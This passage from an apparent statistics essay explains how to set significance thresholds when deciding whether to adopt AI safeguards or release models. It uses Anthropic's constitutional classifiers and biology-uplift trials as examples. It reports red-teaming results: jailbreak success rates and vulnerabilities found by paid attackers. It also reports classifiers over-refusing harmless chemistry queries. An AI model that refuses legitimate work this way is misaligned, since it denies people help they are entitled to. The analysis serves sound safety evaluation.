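More noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass because the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate before comparing it with the tolerance. With a standard error of 0.10, any estimate above −0.2145 passes, so the update would pass even if the test measured its true effect of −0.20 exactly. With extremely noisy data, the release probability approaches 95% no matter how harmful the update is. A developer could therefore improve a harmful update's chance of passing by running a smaller test. Under the non-inferiority rule, more noise raises the estimate needed to pass, and the release probability for an unacceptable update never exceeds 5%.

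Making the significance level stricter also has opposite effects under the two rules. If the developer requires a 1% level before declaring harm, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.326 and the chance of releasing the harmful update rises from 56% to about 80%, so the stricter standard of evidence makes the decision less safe.

The non-inferiority rule can reject harmless updates when the estimates are imprecise. With a standard error of 0.10, an update that changes nothing would pass only 13% of the time, compared with 98% under the no-detected-harm rule. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their procedure on a public dataset of digits. Every run kept the incumbent because there was too little data to certify any of the candidates.

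The rules differ just as much when an update is only slightly too harmful. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update with a true worsening of 0.022 and a tolerance of 0.020, using 512 test examples. The no-detected-harm rule led to its release in 92.7% of 20,000 trials, the point-estimate rule in 41.2%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.9%.

For the attack success rate in the safeguard example, the estimated improvement is 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.8. If the developer tolerates no worsening, the candidate passes the point-estimate and no-detected-harm rules but fails the non-inferiority rule, because the pessimistic reading is a worsening of 0.32 points. It would pass all three rules if the developer tolerated a worsening of more than 0.32 points.

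### How Anthropic read a rise in refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic has since improved on. One extra language model screens the user's prompt, another screens the answer as the main model writes it, and either can block the exchange. On a large set of synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's defences, the safeguard cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

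The side effect was harder to judge. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), calls this rise "not statistically significant" and concludes that the classifiers did not substantially increase refusals of harmless queries.

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations means 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues put a separate error bar around each system's refusal rate, as if the rates came from separate samples of conversations. But these classifiers can only add refusals to those the model already makes. If Anthropic ran the same conversations through both systems and kept the model's own answers fixed, then 19 conversations went from answered to refused and none went the other way. In a paired test, the probability of getting that result by chance is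 the same as that of getting 19 heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin, about one in 500,000.

The classifiers therefore almost certainly increase refusals, but a test against zero can't show whether the increase is small enough to accept. When Sharma and colleagues tuned the classifiers, they allowed at most 0.5 points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If the same limit is applied to the 5,000 conversations for illustration, the classifiers would pass on the point estimate of 0.38 points. They would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test, because the one-sided upper 95% limit for 19 refusals is about 0.56 points. "No substantial increase" is a defensible reading if a rise of 0.56 points would be tolerable, but the lack of statistical significance does not support it.

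An average over all users also does not show which users over-refusal affects most. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat and found that the model alone refused 3.6% of them. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. A developer who had identified chemistry students and researchers as the people over-refusal was likely to affect would have set a separate tolerance for them.

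The same 0.38-point rise was described more favorably when the system was new than after a newer one had been developed. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues cited it as evidence that their system was practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that refusal rate and computing cost had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also lists the rise as a real drawback that frustrates users.

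A developer has to specify exactly which incumbent it is comparing the candidate with, because the measured improvement depends on that choice. Cunningham and colleagues' replacement system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of running in the background on real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%.

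The evidence for better protection was weaker than the evidence for lower computing overhead. Paid attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If the two were equally robust and the attempts independent, a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues still rank the new system as the most robust they tested, and add that nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Anthropic treated a non-significant rise in refusals as negligible and a non-significant fall in vulnerabilities as an improvement, and both readings favoured the new system. Anthropic was probably still right to prefer the new system, but because its computing overhead was only 3.5% of the older design's, rather than because of a significance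 test.

### What "no significant uplift" can support

For dangerous capabilities, the harm to look for is uplift, the extra success people gain from access to a model. If a developer wrongly concludes that there is no uplift, people could be killed or injured in a biological attack. If it wrongly concludes that there is uplift, legitimate researchers lose access to a useful tool.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is now a historical study because it tested GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 experts, who were biologists with doctorates, and 50 students, who had studied at least some biology at university. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88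 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts, who had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

OpenAI ran a separate one-sided test for each metric, task and group, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. Five metrics, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so correcting for all of them would lower alpha from 0.05 to 0.001. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that.

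OpenAI had intended the study as a "tripwire" for dangerous models. The null hypothesis was that GPT-4 gives no uplift, so the correction protected OpenAI from false alarms but increased the public's risk from a missed uplift. With 25 people per cell, a test at 0.05 has about an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect. At 0.001, the chance is only about a quarter.

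Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that Bonferroni corrections are meant for fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) also identified the correction as the core of the criticism of the study. Choosing a primary metric before the experiment would have largely avoided the dispute. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends this practice for engineering studies in general.

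Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. He also noted that on one task, four of 25 experts reached the high score with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it, but an exact test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.17. He was right that such small samples could not show that uplift was absent. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects, and that in risk evaluations a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

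Two years later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more demanding experiment. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. The preregistered main outcome was completing three tasks that model the production of a virus: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

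Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the p-value for this comparison was 0.025. Hong and colleagues also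 pooled all five laboratory tasks after the fact and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if "large" means multiplying novices' success by more than about 2.6. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit from language models, but its confidence interval can also be used for a non-inferiority check. The result could reassure a decision-maker who would tolerate up to a tripling of novices' success, but not one whose limit is less than a doubling.

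The tolerance for uplift should depend on what the uplift would lead to. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The confidence interval excludes a fivefold uplift for the models and novices in the trial. But a doubled risk of an outbreak would be a very large harm, so a sensible tolerance would be well below fivefold. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

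The decision also depends on which event the developer chooses to measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices answered biology questions on a computer. Access to language models multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. If the developer is concerned that novices will obtain expert knowledge, the harm is clearly present. If it is concerned that they will complete the laboratory work, the evidence from the mid-2025 trial is inconclusive, so the developer follows its fallback and either releases the model openly or restricts access to it.

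## Calculating a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Once a developer knows whom each mistake would harm, it can estimate how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other and calculate the significance level with the lowest expected loss. The calculation also requires the prior probability that the candidate works, the size of improvement worth detecting, and the standard error of the estimate. The resulting level can be far above or below 0.05.

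### Deriving the rule

Suppose that only two states of the world are possible. Either the candidate safeguard changes nothing, which is the null hypothesis, or it lowers the attack success rate by exactly two points. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of these states before the test, L₁ the loss from wrongly adopting the candidate, and L₂ the loss from wrongly keeping the incumbent. The expected loss of a test with error rates α and β is then

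p₀L₁α + p₁L₂β.

To make this sum as small as possible, the developer can take each possible test result separately. Suppose a result has probability f₀ under the null hypothesis and f₁ under the alternative. Adopting the candidate after that result adds p₀L₁f₀ to the expected loss, and keeping the incumbent adds p₁L₂f₁. The developer should choose whichever action adds less, so it should adopt the candidate when

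f₁/f₀ > (L₁/L₂) × (p₀/p₁).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as probable the result is under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. The right side, w, is the loss ratio multiplied by the prior odds of the null hypothesis. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, w equals the loss ratio. This w is the likelihood-ratio cut-off that Neyman and Pearson left to the investigator.

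To turn w into a significance level, let θ be the standardised difference, the improvement worth detecting divided by the standard error. For a normally distributed estimate that lies z standard errors above zero, the likelihood ratio is exp(θz − θ²/2). This exceeds w when z is greater than θ/2 + ln w/θ, which gives

α = Φ(−ln w/θ − θ/2) and β = Φ(ln w/θ − θ/2),

where Φ(x) is the area under the normal curve to the left of x. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, a review written for designers of drug trials, states the result in this form. When w is 1, the threshold lies halfway between no improvement and the improvement worth detecting. A higher w moves it up and a lower w moves it down.

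The idea dates back to at least 1960, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed an "equal-probability" test, which sets α and β equal. This is the best test when w is 1. Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley later argued for minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. Someone who is indifferent between two pairs of error rates should also be indifferent to a coin toss that picks one of them, and the coin toss has error rates halfway between the two pairs. On a graph of β against α, any set of pairs that this person considers equally good must therefore lie on a straight line with slope −w. A researcher who fixes α at 0.05 and then minimises β ranks the pairs differently.

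### The threshold for the safeguard

In the safeguard example, the improvement worth detecting is two points and the standard error is 0.8 points, so θ is 2.5. Suppose the developer considers the two states equally likely and judges that wrongly keeping the incumbent is four times as bad as wrongly adopting the candidate. Then w is 1/4. Its logarithm is −1.386, and dividing by 2.5 gives −0.555, so the threshold for z is 1.25 − 0.555 = 0.695. At this threshold, α is 0.243 and β is 0.036. The developer adopts the candidate if the observed improvement is at least 0.56 points.

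If a missed improvement counts as a loss of 1 and a pointless adoption as a loss of 0.25, the expected loss at a threshold of 0.243 is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.243 + 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.048. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, β is 0.196 and the expected loss is 0.104. Over a hundred such decisions, the developer would lose the equivalent of about ten missed improvements at the conventional threshold, instead of about five.

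The table repeats the calculation for two other loss ratios, again with a missed improvement as the unit of loss.

| Loss ratio | Best α | β | Observed improvement needed | Expected loss | Expected loss at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.243 | 0.036 | 0.56 points | 0.048 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 1.00 points | 0.106 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.243 | 1.44 points | 0.193 | 0.198 |

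If wrongly adopting the candidate is four times as bad as the other error, following the convention adds almost nothing to the expected loss. But the developer would use the same level if the other error were four times as bad, and it would then more than double the expected loss.

The observed one-point improvement is equally probable in both states, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the decision depends only on the losses and prior odds. With a loss ratio of 1/4 the developer adopts the candidate, and with a ratio of 4 it keeps the incumbent. The same data can justify either action because they favour neither state and the developer still has to run one of the two safeguards.

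Prior odds matter as much as losses. If nine in ten earlier candidates were useless, the prior odds of the null hypothesis are 9, and a loss ratio of 1/4 gives a w of 2.25. The best α falls from 0.243 to 0.058, and the one-point improvement no longer meets the threshold. This α is close to the conventional 0.05 only because the poor record of earlier candidates happens to offset the large loss from missing a good one.

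Daniël Lakens, who led the 2018 call for researchers to justify their significance levels, promoted the method to psychologists in a blog post (Lakens, 2019). He and Maximilian Maier then published a 2022 primer, also called *Justify Your Alpha*, along with free software. The software's guide, *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025), gives an example with 2,000 studies. Half test for a real effect of half a standard deviation, with 64 people in each group, and the other half test for an effect that doesn't exist. At a two-sided level of 0.05, the researchers would make 50 Type I errors and 200 Type II errors. At 0.10, they would make 100 Type I errors and 122 Type II errors, which is 28 fewer in total. If they considered Type I errors four times as bad as Type II errors, the best level would be 0.033.

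### The loss ratio behind a fixed level

The formula also works in reverse. For any significance level, there is one value of w that would make it the best choice:

w = exp(θz − θ²/2), where z is the critical value for that level.

A one-sided level of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.645, which gives a w of 2.7 when θ is 2.5. At even prior odds, a developer who uses this level in the safeguard test is therefore acting as if wrongly adopting the candidate were 2.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping the incumbent.

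To find the loss ratio that makes 0.05 the best level, the developer has to work out how much β would fall if α rose slightly. In the safeguard test, raising α from 0.050 to 0.051 lowers β by about 0.0027, so the change is worth making unless a wrong adoption is at least 2.7 times as bad as a missed improvement. Many researchers would have guessed a ratio of four. Jacob Cohen recommended in 1988 that studies have 80% power at the 5% level, and Lakens and Maier note that this treats Type I errors as four times as bad as Type II errors, because the tester tolerates a Type II error rate of 20% and a Type I error rate of 5%. But four is the ratio of the two error rates, which is not the loss ratio that makes 0.05 the best level.

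The implied ratio changes with the number of prompts because a larger test lowers the standard error and raises θ. The table shows the ratio implied by a level of 0.05 at three sample sizes, and the levels the developer should have used for two fixed loss ratios.

| Prompts | θ | Loss ratio implied by α = 0.05 | Best α for a ratio of 4 | Best α for a ratio of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 0.041 | 0.686 |
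| 1,600 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.036 | 0.243 |
| 6,400 | 5 | 1/72 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

With 6,400 prompts and α at 0.05, the developer would miss a two-point improvement only about once in 2,500 tests, but would still adopt a useless candidate once in 20. This threshold makes sense only if missing the improvement is 72 times as bad as adopting a useless candidate. The developer's view of the two errors has not changed since the smaller test, but by holding α fixed, it has used all the extra data to reduce missed improvements. *Adaptative significance levels in normal mean hypothesis testing* (2018) explains that fixing the loss ratio instead makes both error rates fall as the sample grows.

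At even prior odds, a one-sided threshold of 0.05 implies that a wrong adoption is at most 3.9 times as bad as a missed improvement, regardless of the number of prompts. A developer who believes it is ten times as bad therefore can't justify using 0.05.

*How to Choose the Level of Significance*, a teaching note by Kim (2015), shows how unequal the two error rates can become when the significance level is fixed. In Kim's example, the true mean is either 0 or 0.5, and single observations have a standard deviation of 2. At a fixed level of 0.05, β (the probability of missing a true mean of 0.5) is 0.80 with ten observations and 0.004 with 300. If the tester instead sets the two error rates equal, both are 0.35 with ten observations and 0.015 with 300. Kim credits the economist Edward Leamer, who argued in 1978 that the level should depend on the sample size and the expected losses.

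The biologists Mudge, Baker and colleagues made the same point in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (2012) to argue against the common claim that a single level keeps value judgements out of statistics. A researcher who wants a significant result at 0.05 can collect a large sample, and one who doesn't can collect a small one, so a fixed level only moves the judgement to the choice of sample size. They asked whether natural-resource companies should be encouraged to design environmental studies too small to detect anything but extreme damage. Mudge reported in *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (Journal of Ecology, 2012) that Canada's programme for monitoring environmental effects had implicitly given the two errors different relative costs in different studies by using 0.05 throughout.

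Researchers who can't state a loss ratio or an effect size can use Lakens and Maier's software to lower α as the sample grows, just enough that a significant result never supports the null hypothesis over the alternative. Under the software's default assumptions about effect sizes, α for a two-sided test comparing two groups of 100 people is 0.046. This more modest correction doesn't account for the costs of the two errors.

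### Levels for drug trials

Economists have applied the method in most detail to drug approval, where the usual one-sided significance level is 2.5% whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the levels that would minimise the expected harm to patients from wrong decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The best level was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

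Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the calculation in a working paper of the same title. They measured both losses on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death, using US figures on deaths and disability in 2010. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 per patient and prostate cancer 0.05. They gave the side effects of an ineffective drug a score of 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer was therefore about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, rejecting an effective drug was slightly less bad than approving an ineffective one. They assumed that a drug had a 50% chance of working.

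The losses explain only part of the gap between 28% and 1.2%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also let the size of each trial vary, and the best trial had 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. If the two sizes were swapped, Grieve's formula would give a best level of about 5% for pancreatic cancer and about 6% for prostate cancer.

Their estimate of the loss from rejecting a good drug is probably too high. They set it equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if an effective drug would remove all of it. But the drugs in their model improve the outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a good drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would be about equally bad and the best level for the same trial would be about 8%, which is much lower than 28% but still three times the usual level.

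Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that the standard design, a trial at the 2.5% level with 90% power, is the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 of the leading causes of death that they studied are more severe than that. The comparison gives FDA officials a specific number to defend or reject. It does not prove that the FDA is too strict, since its officials may doubt that half of all drugs work or may have other reasons for caution.

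### Choosing the sample size at the same time

Researchers usually fix α at 0.05 and power at 80%, then work out how much data they need. In the safeguard example, they would need about 1,580 prompts to detect a two-point improvement. This calculation relies on two conventions and does not include the price of a prompt.

An alternative is to set a limit on the weighted average of the two error rates and find the smallest sample that meets it. Grieve does this for a trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome, treating Type I errors as three times as bad as Type II errors. With 64 patients per group, the best α is 0.036, β is 0.153 and the weighted average is 0.065. Reducing the average to 0.05 requires 78 patients per group, and the best α falls to 0.028. Lakens and Maier's software can do the same calculation. But the 0.05 limit is also arbitrary, so this method still relies on a convention,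 now applied to the weighted average.

Montazerhodjat and Lo avoided this by including the cost of the trial in the expected loss. In their model, each extra patient may receive an ineffective drug with side effects, and also delays an effective drug for everyone else who has the disease. A developer can include the cost of its test in the same way. Suppose that missing a two-point improvement costs the equivalent of $100,000, a pointless adoption costs $25,000, and each prompt costs $1 to run and grade. With even prior odds, the totals are:

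| Prompts | Best α | Expected loss from errors | Cost of the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.460 | $8,140 | $800 | $8,940 |
| 1,600 | 0.243 | $4,820 | $1,600 | $6,420 |
| 3,200 | 0.084 | $1,830 | $3,200 | $5,030 |
| 6,400 | 0.013 | $300 | $6,400 | $6,700 |

The total is lowest at about 3,300 prompts, with an α of roughly 0.08. The best α for this developer depends on the price of data as well as on the two losses. If prompts were much cheaper, the developer should run a larger test with a stricter α, even with the same two losses. It therefore needs to know how large the test will be before it can convert a loss ratio into an α.

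The ratio is enough to find the best α for a given sample size. To choose the sample size, the developer also has to express the losses in the same units as the cost of the test, which is a harder judgement.

### The choice of alternative

The calculated level depends heavily on the improvement the developer considers worth detecting. The next table varies only that improvement, keeping the loss ratio at 1/4 and the number of prompts at 1,600.

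| Improvement worth detecting | Best α | Observed improvement needed | Decision after a one-point improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.686 | −0.4 points | Adopt |
| 2 points | 0.243 | 0.6 points | Adopt |
| 3 points | 0.066 | 1.2 points | Keep |

If the only possibilities are no improvement and a three-point improvement, an observed improvement of one point is evidence for no improvement. If the alternative to no improvement is instead a one-point improvement, the test is so imprecise that the developer should adopt the candidate even when it scores slightly worse than the incumbent. The developer therefore has to choose the alternative, like the significance level, before it sees the data.

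Mudge and colleagues re-analysed a published study that compared tadpole numbers in eight lakes that had never held fish with numbers in three lakes from which biologists had removed the fish. The p-value was 0.14, and the original author found no significant difference. Mudge and colleagues calculated best significance levels of 0.19, 0.27 and 0.32 for large, medium and small effects, and the difference was significant at all three. They acknowledged that eleven lakes were too few for a firm conclusion. For the small effect, the average of the two error rates was 44% even at the best level, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

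In another study, of gene activity and aerobic capacity in 43 men, the p-value was 0.0012. The result remained significant if the researchers cared about genes that explain a quarter or half of the variation in aerobic capacity. If they cared only about genes that explain three-quarters of it, the best significance level was 0.00003 and the result was not significant. This is reasonable because an effect that strong would almost certainly have produced a much smaller p-value.

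A deeper difficulty is that real improvements are not limited to two values. Grieve recalculated the restless legs example with a null hypothesis covering every drug no better than placebo, an alternative covering every drug that is better, and a wide prior distribution centred on the expected benefit. With the same data and losses, the best α rose from 0.036 to 0.275. Drugs that are clearly worse than placebo almost never pass the test, so false positives are much rarer, on average, than in a calculation where every ineffective drug has exactly zero effect.

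This change can reverse the decision about the safeguard. Suppose a wrong adoption is four times as bad as a missed improvement. The developer should adopt the candidate if the probability that it is worse than the incumbent is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the developer initially considers every true difference equally plausible, that probability equals the one-sided p-value of 10.6%, so the developer should adopt the candidate. With the two-point alternative and the same loss ratio, the best α was 0.036. The p-value of 0.106 is above that threshold, so the developer should keep the incumbent.

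The better calculation depends on the safeguard. Many proposed safeguards do nothing, so a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference describes them fairly. A heavily reworked safeguard almost certainly raises or lowers the attack success rate, so the broader hypotheses fit it better. But the calculation that uses the broader hypotheses treats a tiny worsening as just as bad as a large one, and the developer can correct this only by making the loss depend on the size of the difference.

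### Uncertain losses

Critics of the method also object that nobody knows the losses from each error. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, derives the same threshold for a factory that sorts good devices from faulty ones, but doubts that researchers can use it widely. His main example is a test for global warming, where the losses from a false conclusion are too hard to calculate because they depend on every decision people might base on it. Like Fisher's complaint about scientific discoveries, this objection has less force against a developer choosing between two safeguards.

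Machete's other example is drug development, where he thinks it more reasonable to keep false positives rare than to assign a loss to them. But a regulator who does this is still using a loss ratio, which Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated. Mudge and colleagues suggest treating the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. That suggestion is hard to defend for a safeguard, because equal losses are as much a guess as any other ratio and the developer usually knows something about who would be harmed.

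A rough guess of the loss ratio is often good enough. If the true ratio in the safeguard example is 1/4, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.048. Guessing 1/2 or 1/8 instead raises the expected loss to about 0.052, and guessing 1 raises it to 0.066, still well below the 0.104 from using the conventional level of 0.05. The developer would have to overestimate the ratio more than tenfold to do worse than the convention. If the true ratio were near 2.7, however, 0.05 would be the best level, and any calculation based on a wrong guess would do worse.

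*Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) describes the usual calculation as a "local view of optimization", valid only for particular settings such as the effect size and sample size. It argues that testing at several levels may have a lower average error cost than using one level calculated from wrongly guessed inputs. For example, a developer could adopt the candidate for all traffic if it passes at 0.036, and for half of the traffic if it passes only at 0.243.

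Suppose the developer thinks loss ratios of 1/4 and 4 are equally likely, and that the worse mistake causes a loss of 1 in either case. If it picks the level suited to one ratio, its expected loss is 0.048 if that ratio is true and 0.126 if the other is. If it uses both levels and a half-adoption causes half of each loss, its expected loss is 0.087 whichever ratio is true. Using both levels therefore avoids the higher expected loss of a wrong guess, but is no better on average than picking one level at random.

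The developer can do better by averaging the losses before calculating the level. Each mistake then has an average loss of 0.625, so the loss ratio is 1 and the best α is 0.106. The expected loss is 0.066 under either of the two original ratios. Testing at several levels makes more sense when partial adoption has its own advantages. For instance, a developer that can restrict the candidate to high-risk topics may avoid most of the extra refusals while still blocking the most dangerous attacks. It should then calculate a separate threshold for restricted use, based on the losses for that action.

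## Thresholds when the loss depends on the size of the difference

The calculations so far have given every wrong adoption the same loss, however bad the candidate is, which is often unrealistic. If attackers make a million attempts a month, a candidate that raises the attack success rate by 0.1 points lets through 1,000 more attacks, while one that raises it by three points lets through 30,000. The smaller mistake matters much less, and is also harder for a test to prevent.

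A developer can instead make the loss proportional to the size of the difference. If it knows roughly how much candidates tend to help or harm, it can adopt a candidate whenever the expected improvement exceeds the cost of switching. If it doesn't know this, it can choose the threshold that limits its worst expected loss. Both methods give a more lenient threshold than 0.05 unless switching is expensive or harm counts far more than benefit.

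### Weighing the expected gain against the cost of switching

Suppose that before the test the developer thinks the true improvement follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The test then gives an estimate D̂ with standard error σ. By Bayes' rule, the expected improvement after the test is

m = (τ²D̂ + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²).

This is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean, and a noisier test moves it closer to the prior mean. Let c be the switching cost, expressed as the improvement that would just pay for installing and running the candidate and for any extra refusals. The developer should adopt the candidate when m is greater than c, which happens when

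z > c/σ + (c − μ)σ/τ².

The significance level is the area under the normal curve above this value of z.

In the safeguard example, the standard error is 0.8 points. Suppose the prior mean is −0.2 points, because most new safeguards do little and some make things worse, and the prior standard deviation is one point. With no switching cost, the threshold for z is 0.16, so α is 0.44 and the developer adopts any candidate with an observed improvement of at least 0.13 points. With a switching cost of half a point, the threshold for z is 1.185, α is 0.12, and the observed improvement must be at least 0.95 points. The observed one-point improvement is just enough. After seeing it, the developer expects a true improvement of 0.53 points, slightly more than the switching cost. The candidate still has a 20% chance of being worse than the incumbent, which the expected improvement already takes into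 account.

The table shows the average gain per candidate tested, in percentage points and net of any switching cost, if the developer uses each level repeatedly on candidates of this kind.

| Significance level | No switching cost | Switching cost of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

If switching causes no loss, a developer that uses a threshold of 0.05 gives up about 40% of the possible gain. If switching causes a loss of half a point, the developer gives up only about 9%. A developer that overlooked this loss and used 0.44 would do much worse than one that used the conventional 0.05.

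At a level of 0.44, about a quarter of the candidates that pass would be worse than the incumbent, but by only 0.4 points on average. The others would be better by about 0.85 points on average.

The best level also depends on the number of prompts. With no switching cost, it rises from 0.37 with 400 prompts to 0.47 with 6,400, because a more precise estimate needs less correction for the pessimistic prior. With a half-point cost, it is 0.08 with 400 prompts, 0.12 with 1,600 and 0.06 with 6,400. With 6,400 prompts and this cost, the developer needs an observed improvement of only 0.61 points, but that is 1.5 standard errors above zero.

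### Turning the rule into a p-value cut-off

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* that a developer can apply this kind of rule with an ordinary p-value. For any prior distribution and any utility function (measure of value) that increases with the true improvement, there is a significance level at which adopting when the p-value is low enough gives the same decision as adopting when the expected utility is positive.

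A larger observed improvement makes large true improvements more probable relative to small ones, so expected utility rises with the estimate and can change from negative to positive only once. The p-value falls as the estimate rises, so expected utility reaches zero at a single p-value. A developer can therefore keep its existing test software and change only the cut-off, although it has to recalculate the cut-off whenever the standard error changes.

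Utility may not always increase as the attack success rate falls, because a very large fall may mean that the candidate refuses almost everything. If the developer would value such a candidate less than one with a moderate improvement, no single cut-off on attack success can represent the developer's preferences.

Under that condition, the developer can count harm more heavily than benefit. If it counts a worsening four times as heavily as an equal improvement, the best level is 0.19, given the same prior and no switching cost. The same ratio gave a level of 0.036 when every error of a given type had the same loss and the only alternative was a two-point improvement. For 0.05 to be the best level here, the developer would have to count a worsening about 20 times as heavily as an equal improvement.

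### Minimax regret

A developer testing a new kind of safeguard may have no basis for a prior. Wald's minimax principle, which minimises the worst expected loss, is little help here. In the worst case the candidate is terrible, and since any test could miss this, the safest rule is never to adopt anything. Manski's *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (2019) quotes Leonard Savage's 1951 complaint that this criterion is "ultrapessimistic" and can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant data.

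The economist Charles Manski recommends minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision would have been. For a choice between two options, the expected regret of a rule is

probability of choosing the worse option × size of the difference.

This product is small when the options are almost equal, because a mistake causes little loss. It is also small when they are very different, because mistakes are rare. The regret is largest somewhere in between.

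A developer that adopts the candidate whenever it scores better is using a significance level of 0.5. In the safeguard example, its expected regret is largest when the true difference is 0.6 points in either direction. It then chooses the worse safeguard 23% of the time, so the expected regret is about 0.14 points. With a level of 0.05, the expected regret is largest when the candidate is truly better by about 1.2 points. The developer would miss that improvement 58% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.67 points, nearly five times as large.

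Raising the threshold above zero reduces the largest regret from wrong adoptions but increases the largest regret from missed improvements. Lowering it below zero does the reverse. A threshold of zero is therefore best if the developer weights both kinds of regret equally.

Manski illustrates the difference from conventional testing with a hypothetical cancer treatment. Patients live for an average of one year with the existing treatment, and either four months or five years with the new one. A conventional trial has a Type I error rate of 5% and a Type II error rate of 20%. If the new treatment is worse, the expected regret is 5% of eight months, or about 12 days. If it is better, the expected regret is 20% of four years, or 9.6 months. Swapping the two error rates would cut the largest expected regret from 9.6 months to 2.4 months.

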